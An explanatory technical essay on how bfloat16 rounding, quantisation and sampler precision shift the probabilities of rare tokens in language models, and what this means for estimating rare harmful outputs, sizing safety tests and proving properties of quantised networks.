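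A logit error changes rare tokens by the largest factor. Suppose two programs run the same model, and let $k$ be a token's probability in the first program divided by its probability in the second. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $p$ is the token's probability in the first program and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the second program raises the other tokens' logits relative to this one. With $\varepsilon = 0.125$, a token with a probability of 0.99 has a $k$ of only 1.001, while a token with a probability of 0.0001 has a $k$ of 1.13.

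Two programs can compute different logits for the same model even if both use bfloat16. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) models the difference as a small, bounded error on every logit and lists the order of additions as one cause. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The logits can also differ because one program rounds an intermediate result to bfloat16 before the next operation while the other keeps it in 32 bits, as *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) describes.

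### MiniMax-M1's output layer

Such differences matter in reinforcement learning, where one program generates replies quickly and another recalculates each token's probability to update the weights. The two programs should produce identical probabilities. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that, in training a large reasoning model, the probabilities differed so much that the model's rewards failed to grow. The developers checked the network layer by layer and traced most of the error to large activations in the output layer. Computing that layer in 32 bits raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from just over 0.9 to about 0.99, and the rewards then rose. Smaller models with ordinary attention had not shown the problem.

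Rounding a large activation can shift a logit just as it can shift a monitor's score. In bfloat16, rounding can change an activation near 200 by 0.5. If a token's weight for that channel is 0.1, its logit then shifts by 0.05. Such shifts change the token probabilities only if the channel's weights differ between tokens, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged.

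The developers don't give the size of the activations, and their wording could refer to either the inputs of the output layer or the logits. These may not be massive activations like those in Llama 2, which the last layers mostly cancel. The improved correlation is also weak evidence about rare tokens, because it hardly changes if a token has a probability of 0.0001 in one program and 0.0002 in the other.

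*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) also identifies the output layer as the main source of logit differences between precisions, and recalculates that layer in 32 bits. Extending the recalculation to earlier layers made the outputs agree less. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) found similarly mixed results when matching a bfloat16 reference. Running everything in 32 bits brought the Jais model much closer to the reference. In another comparison, the 32-bit calculation raised the squared error of the logits by 10.7 per cent but lowered that of the probabilities by 8.9 per cent. The reference contains rounding errors that a more accurate calculation doesn't reproduce.

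Small errors also build up over a reply, because the probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token's log-probability has an independent error of about 0.01, the log-probability of a 10,000-token reply has an error of about 1, which changes the reply's probability by a factor of about 2.7. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) found that the mismatch between training and inference in bfloat16 grew with the length of the reply and was about 24 times smaller in float16. Float16's extra fraction bits reduce these errors, but a model such as Gemma 3 would overflow in that format.

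### A sampler that dropped the most likely token

Mixed precision can also remove a highly probable token. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that in December 2024 the company found that its software for Google's TPUs occasionally dropped the most probable token when the sampling temperature was zero, the setting at which a model should always pick that token. The model computed probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler moved some operations to 32 bits to save time. As a result, operations that should have given the same most likely token sometimes gave different ones.

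For example, suppose one operation computes the highest token probability as 0.7 in 32 bits, and a second operation keeps only tokens that reach this maximum. If the second operation reads the bfloat16 copy, the top token's probability is rounded to 0.6992, so the token is dropped.

Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 after rewriting the sampling code to fix the precision problem. Removing the workaround exposed a separate compiler bug in a fast, approximate search for the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug depended on the batch size and on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5, switched to an exact search and moved more operations to 32 bits.

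In the same weeks, an unrelated misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, such as Thai characters in an English reply. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's account does not link these faults to large activations, but they are still good evidence that ordinary evaluations can miss errors in individual tokens, even when those errors reach many users.

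### Random numbers with too few bits

Samplers often exclude rare tokens deliberately. Anthropic uses top-p sampling, which samples only from the most likely tokens, adding them until their total probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. A token outside this set is never sampled, even if its softmax probability is above zero. Rounding can move tokens near the threshold into or out of the set, so a test for rare outputs has to use the same sampler as the deployed system.

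A sampler can also cut off the tail by accident. One common way to draw a token is the Gumbel-max trick. For each token, the software draws a uniform random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, turns it into noise, and picks the token with the highest sum:

$$g_i = -\log(-\log u_i), \qquad \text{choice} = \arg\max_i\,(\log p_i + g_i)$$

With exact arithmetic, this picks each token with its correct probability. A rare token needs a very large $g_i$ to win, which requires a $u_i$ very close to 1. The largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1 is $1 - 2^{-24}$, which limits the noise to 16.6. In 64 bits the limit is 36.7. In bfloat16, which has 8 significant bits, the largest number below 1 is $1 - 2^{-8}$, so the limit is 5.5.

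Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, derived a formula for the resulting probabilities. If there are only two tokens and the rarer one has probability $p$, it becomes

$$p' = p\, e^{(2 - 1/p)\,e^{-M}}$$

where $M$ is the largest possible noise. The table gives $p'$ as a share of $p$:

| Correct probability | $M = 16.6$ (24 bits) | $M = 5.5$ (8 bits) |
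|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 68% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 2% |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | almost 0 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 55% | almost 0 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.3% | almost 0 |

The cut-off is therefore near $2^{-24}$ (6 in 100 million) for 24 bits and near $2^{-8}$ (0.4 per cent) for 8 bits. The formula treats the noise as continuous below its limit, but a real 8-bit generator would also produce many ties.

Zheng and colleagues found the effect in masked diffusion models, which start from a fully masked text and reveal its tokens over many steps. At each step a masked position usually stays masked, so each possible token has a tiny probability of appearing there. With 50,000 steps, a position has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being revealed in the first step. A token that should appear in 0.1 per cent of those reveals therefore has a probability of 2 in 100 million. The 24-bit limit cuts that probability by about 95 per cent.

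The team generated texts in 2,048 steps and measured their entropy, which falls when a text uses less varied tokens, and their perplexity under another language model:

| Sampling | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 31.24 | 5.17 |
| 64 bits | 126.11 | 5.66 |
| 64 bits with the 32-bit limit | 28.64 | 5.12 |

The last row isolates the cause because it restores the limit and leaves everything else in 64 bits. The low perplexity came from less varied text, though earlier work had taken it as a sign of quality. At 50,000 steps, one model mostly repeated the word "lane". After the correction, the diffusion models had a perplexity of around 100, compared with less than 40 for ordinary language models trained the same way.

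Ordinary language models draw each token only once. Zheng and colleagues note that Llama and Mistral sample with PyTorch's standard function, which also uses the Gumbel-max trick, and found no notable problem when drawing token by token in 32 bits. This suggests that text quality doesn't suffer, but a token with a probability of one in a billion would practically never appear in such a sampler's output. Drawing the random numbers in bfloat16 would be far worse. The postmortem describes bfloat16 probabilities, not bfloat16 random numbers, so the 8-bit column shows a mistake programmers could make rather than a known fault in a deployed system.

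### Sampling the same prompt 10,000 times

Even without rounding, rare outputs are easy to miss. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five chat models 313 harmful requests with no attempt to get around refusal. They compared a single reply made of the most likely tokens with 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply:

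| Model | Single reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these harmful replies may be mistakes by the automatic judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63 per cent of requests. For Olmo, the judge flagged at least one reply to 17.9 per cent of requests, so its error rate on that model's replies was at most about 1 in 50,000. The rate could be higher for other models.

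### Forecasting from the largest probabilities

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from what they call the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. Their method forecasts the highest such probability among many queries from a much smaller test:

1. It measures the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query, either by sampling many replies or by calculating the probability of one specific harmful reply.
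2. It converts each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$.
3. It takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries with a score above $\psi$.
4. It extends the line to the point where $S = 1/n$, which gives the highest score to expect among $n$ queries, and converts that score back into a probability.

The resulting forecast is

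$$Q(n) = \exp\left(-e^{-\psi_n}\right), \qquad \psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, their distribution approaches one of three types, and the tail of the Gumbel type is linear on this scale.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, with queries that asked for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the actual value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller test with sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method predicted whether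 at least one query would succeed more than half the time, and was correct in 75 per cent of cases.

Rounding affects the first step, and the extrapolation can magnify the resulting error. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a highest elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and a tenth highest of $10^{-7}$. A line through these two points gives a forecast of about $4 \times 10^{-5}$ for the highest probability among 100,000 queries. If rounding doubles only the highest probability in the test, the forecast rises to about $1.7 \times 10^{-4}$, more than four times as high. The real method fits ten points, so one error has less influence, but rounding that consistently raises the probabilities of the riskiest queries more than the others would still change the slope.

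The forecast also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and, implicitly, that developers deploy the same build they tested.

Measuring these probabilities by sampling is expensive, and Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a remedy. Angell and colleagues put this into practice. They add a vector to the model's residual stream that makes harmful replies more common, sample replies $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ from this altered model $q$, and then correct for the change:

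$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here $p$ is the original model, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. The estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

The ratio $p/q$ covers the whole reply, so it accumulates rounding errors from every token. Over 200 tokens, independent errors of 0.01 per token in the logarithm change the ratio by about 15 per cent, while errors that all have the same sign change it by a factor of 7. The software should therefore calculate $p$ with the build that will be deployed. In principle, the software could also compare several builds on the same replies, since each build can assign a probability to a reply that another model wrote. Using the same replies would remove some of the chance variation from the comparison.

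### Estimating when a rare token comes out on top

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ask a different question. They let the model always choose its most likely token, so all the randomness lies in the input, and estimate how often a particular token $t$ comes out on top:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[M_t(x) > M_i(x) \ \text{for all } i \ne t\right]$$

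where $D$ is a distribution of inputs and $M_i(x)$ is the logit of token $i$. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of artificial input, such as random Python tokens. For each model and kind of input, they processed $2^{32}$, or 4.3 billion, random inputs to find the true probabilities, then tested the methods on 256 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method could use the equivalent of only $2^{16}$, or 65,536, runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

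Two of their methods use importance sampling on the inputs. One adjusts each input position separately, using gradients to find the tokens that raise the target's logit. The other changes one position at a time in a random walk towards inputs that give the target a high logit. Both have to find inputs that produce the target.

A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, needs no such input. It works on the vector $\mathbf{v}$ just before the output matrix:

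1. It records $\mathbf{v}$ for $n$ random inputs and rescales the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable, a step called whitening.
2. It splits each vector into a part $\mathbf{a}$ along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder $\mathbf{b}$.
3. It combines every $\mathbf{a}$ with every $\mathbf{b}$, as if the two parts were independent, and counts how many of the $n^2$ combinations make the target win.

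With $n = 2^{16}$, this gives 4.3 billion artificial vectors. A fourth method fits a bell curve to the target's margin over the leading token. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by quadratic logit decomposition, while the bell curve was barely better than a constant guess. Of the two importance sampling methods, the one that treats positions separately did better on smaller models, and the random walk did better on larger ones. Wu and Hilton still see a need for methods that don't search for inputs, because finding a triggering input can be practically impossible. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash, nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output would be easy to estimate.

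Rounding would have its effect when logits are compared, and it would change the probabilities of rarer events proportionally more. Suppose that the target's margin over the leading token follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.25, and that rounding raises every margin by one bfloat16 step of 0.125. The target's probability of winning rises by 26 per cent if it previously needed a margin two standard deviations above average, and by 67 per cent if it needed five. Real rounding errors have mixed signs, but random errors of this size would still make the five-deviation event about 14 per cent more common because they widen the curve.

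Large activations cause a further problem for quadratic logit decomposition. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that whitening makes the parts of a vector uncorrelated but not independent. A few outlier coordinates with heavy tails can leave a dependence that whitening doesn't remove, which they think is why the method tends to overestimate the rarest events. Coarse quantisation could add another error. If an outlier makes the scale so coarse that another coordinate always rounds to zero, that coordinate has zero variance, and whitening would divide by zero.

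Their own method, GA-AMLS, splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with many activation vectors drawn from a fitted distribution, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If half of the vectors pass each stage, 20 stages correspond to a probability of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. The fitted distribution has heavier tails than a normal distribution. Versions of the method that used a normal distribution instead had a median loss 5.12 times as high during tuning.

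On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, GA-AMLS was less biased than quadratic logit decomposition, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which method ranked first depended on how errors were penalised. Quadratic logit decomposition's tendency to overestimate is an advantage if underestimating a danger is much worse than overestimating it. The true values for the rarest outputs are also uncertain, since an event with a probability of $10^{-9}$ occurs only about four times in $2^{32}$ inputs.

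Neither Jones and colleagues nor Wu and Hilton compare number formats in their main experiments. Wu and Hilton's experiment would be easy to repeat with quantised copies of their models, because these are small and the team has published its code. The result might not hold for a large model with massive activations.

### How many samples a comparison needs

Suppose a model shows some dangerous behaviour once in 10,000 prompts. By the formula for the chance of catching a rare overflow, a test of 1,000 prompts has only a 9.5 per cent chance of finding at least one case, so finding none is very weak evidence that the behaviour is absent. If the test finds no cases, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is about 0.3 per cent, 30 times the true rate. It takes about 30,000 prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

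It takes far more to find out whether quantisation has changed the rate. For two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a standard approximation for the number of independent samples per build is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference.

| Rate in the original | Rate in the quantised build | Samples per build |
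|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | twice as high | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | twice as high | 235,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13% higher | 9.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | twice as high | 23.5 million |

The third row corresponds to one bfloat16 step in a rare token's logit, a change that no realistic behavioural test would detect. Refusal audits with a few hundred prompts can detect shifts of several percentage points, but not a rate doubling from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

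Giving both builds the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. About 78,000 are enough if the quantised build fails on every prompt where the original fails and on an equal number of others. Using the same prompts doesn't help if the two builds' failures are unrelated. Importance sampling might reduce the number more, but only if the altered model produces the failures of both builds.

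The samples also have to be independent. Drawing 2,350 replies to each of 100 prompts gives 235,000 replies, but the result mainly describes those 100 prompts. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording can change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude. The judge must also be extremely reliable, because wrongly flagging one reply in 1,000 would produce about 235 false alarms per build, compared with about 24 real cases in the original and 47 in the quantised copy.

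### Proofs about quantised networks

A formal proof can cover inputs that no sample would contain. For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$, a robustness proof establishes that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le r$$

so no change smaller than $r$ can alter the answer. It would be convenient if a proof for a coarse format also held for finer ones. Mirco Giacobbe and co-workers showed in 2020 that this doesn't follow, because robustness need not improve steadily as the number of bits rises.

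The reason is that rounding errors can cancel in one format and add up in the next. Take a tiny classifier that answers "yes" if $0.36x_1 + 0.36x_2 - 0.65x_3$ is positive, and let all three inputs be 1. Each additional bit halves the step to which the software rounds the weights:

| Step | Rounded weights | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 | −0.25 | no |
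| 0.125 | 0.375, 0.375, 0.625 | 0.125 | yes |
| none | 0.36, 0.36, 0.65 | 0.07 | yes |

The exact classifier gives the same answer even if every input changes by up to 5 per cent, and so do the versions with steps of 0.5 and 0.125. The version with a step size between those two is wrong throughout that range. A proof that the exact network, or a version with fewer bits, is robust would therefore give false assurance about this version.

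The estimators of rare behaviour offer no such guarantee for any format. Parulekar and Liu describe theirs as diagnostic evidence, not safety certification, because it depends on a fitted distribution and may count activations that no real text can produce. They also cite 2026 work by Wilson Wu and co-workers, who estimate a network's outputs without sampling by tracking how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. That work covers wide networks with random weights and simple inputs, not trained language models.

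A proof about a particular build must also reproduce its arithmetic exactly. This is manageable for integers, because sums that don't overflow come out the same in any order. In floating point, a proof would have to specify the order of additions and where the software rounds, and a new version of the serving program could change either without changing the weights.
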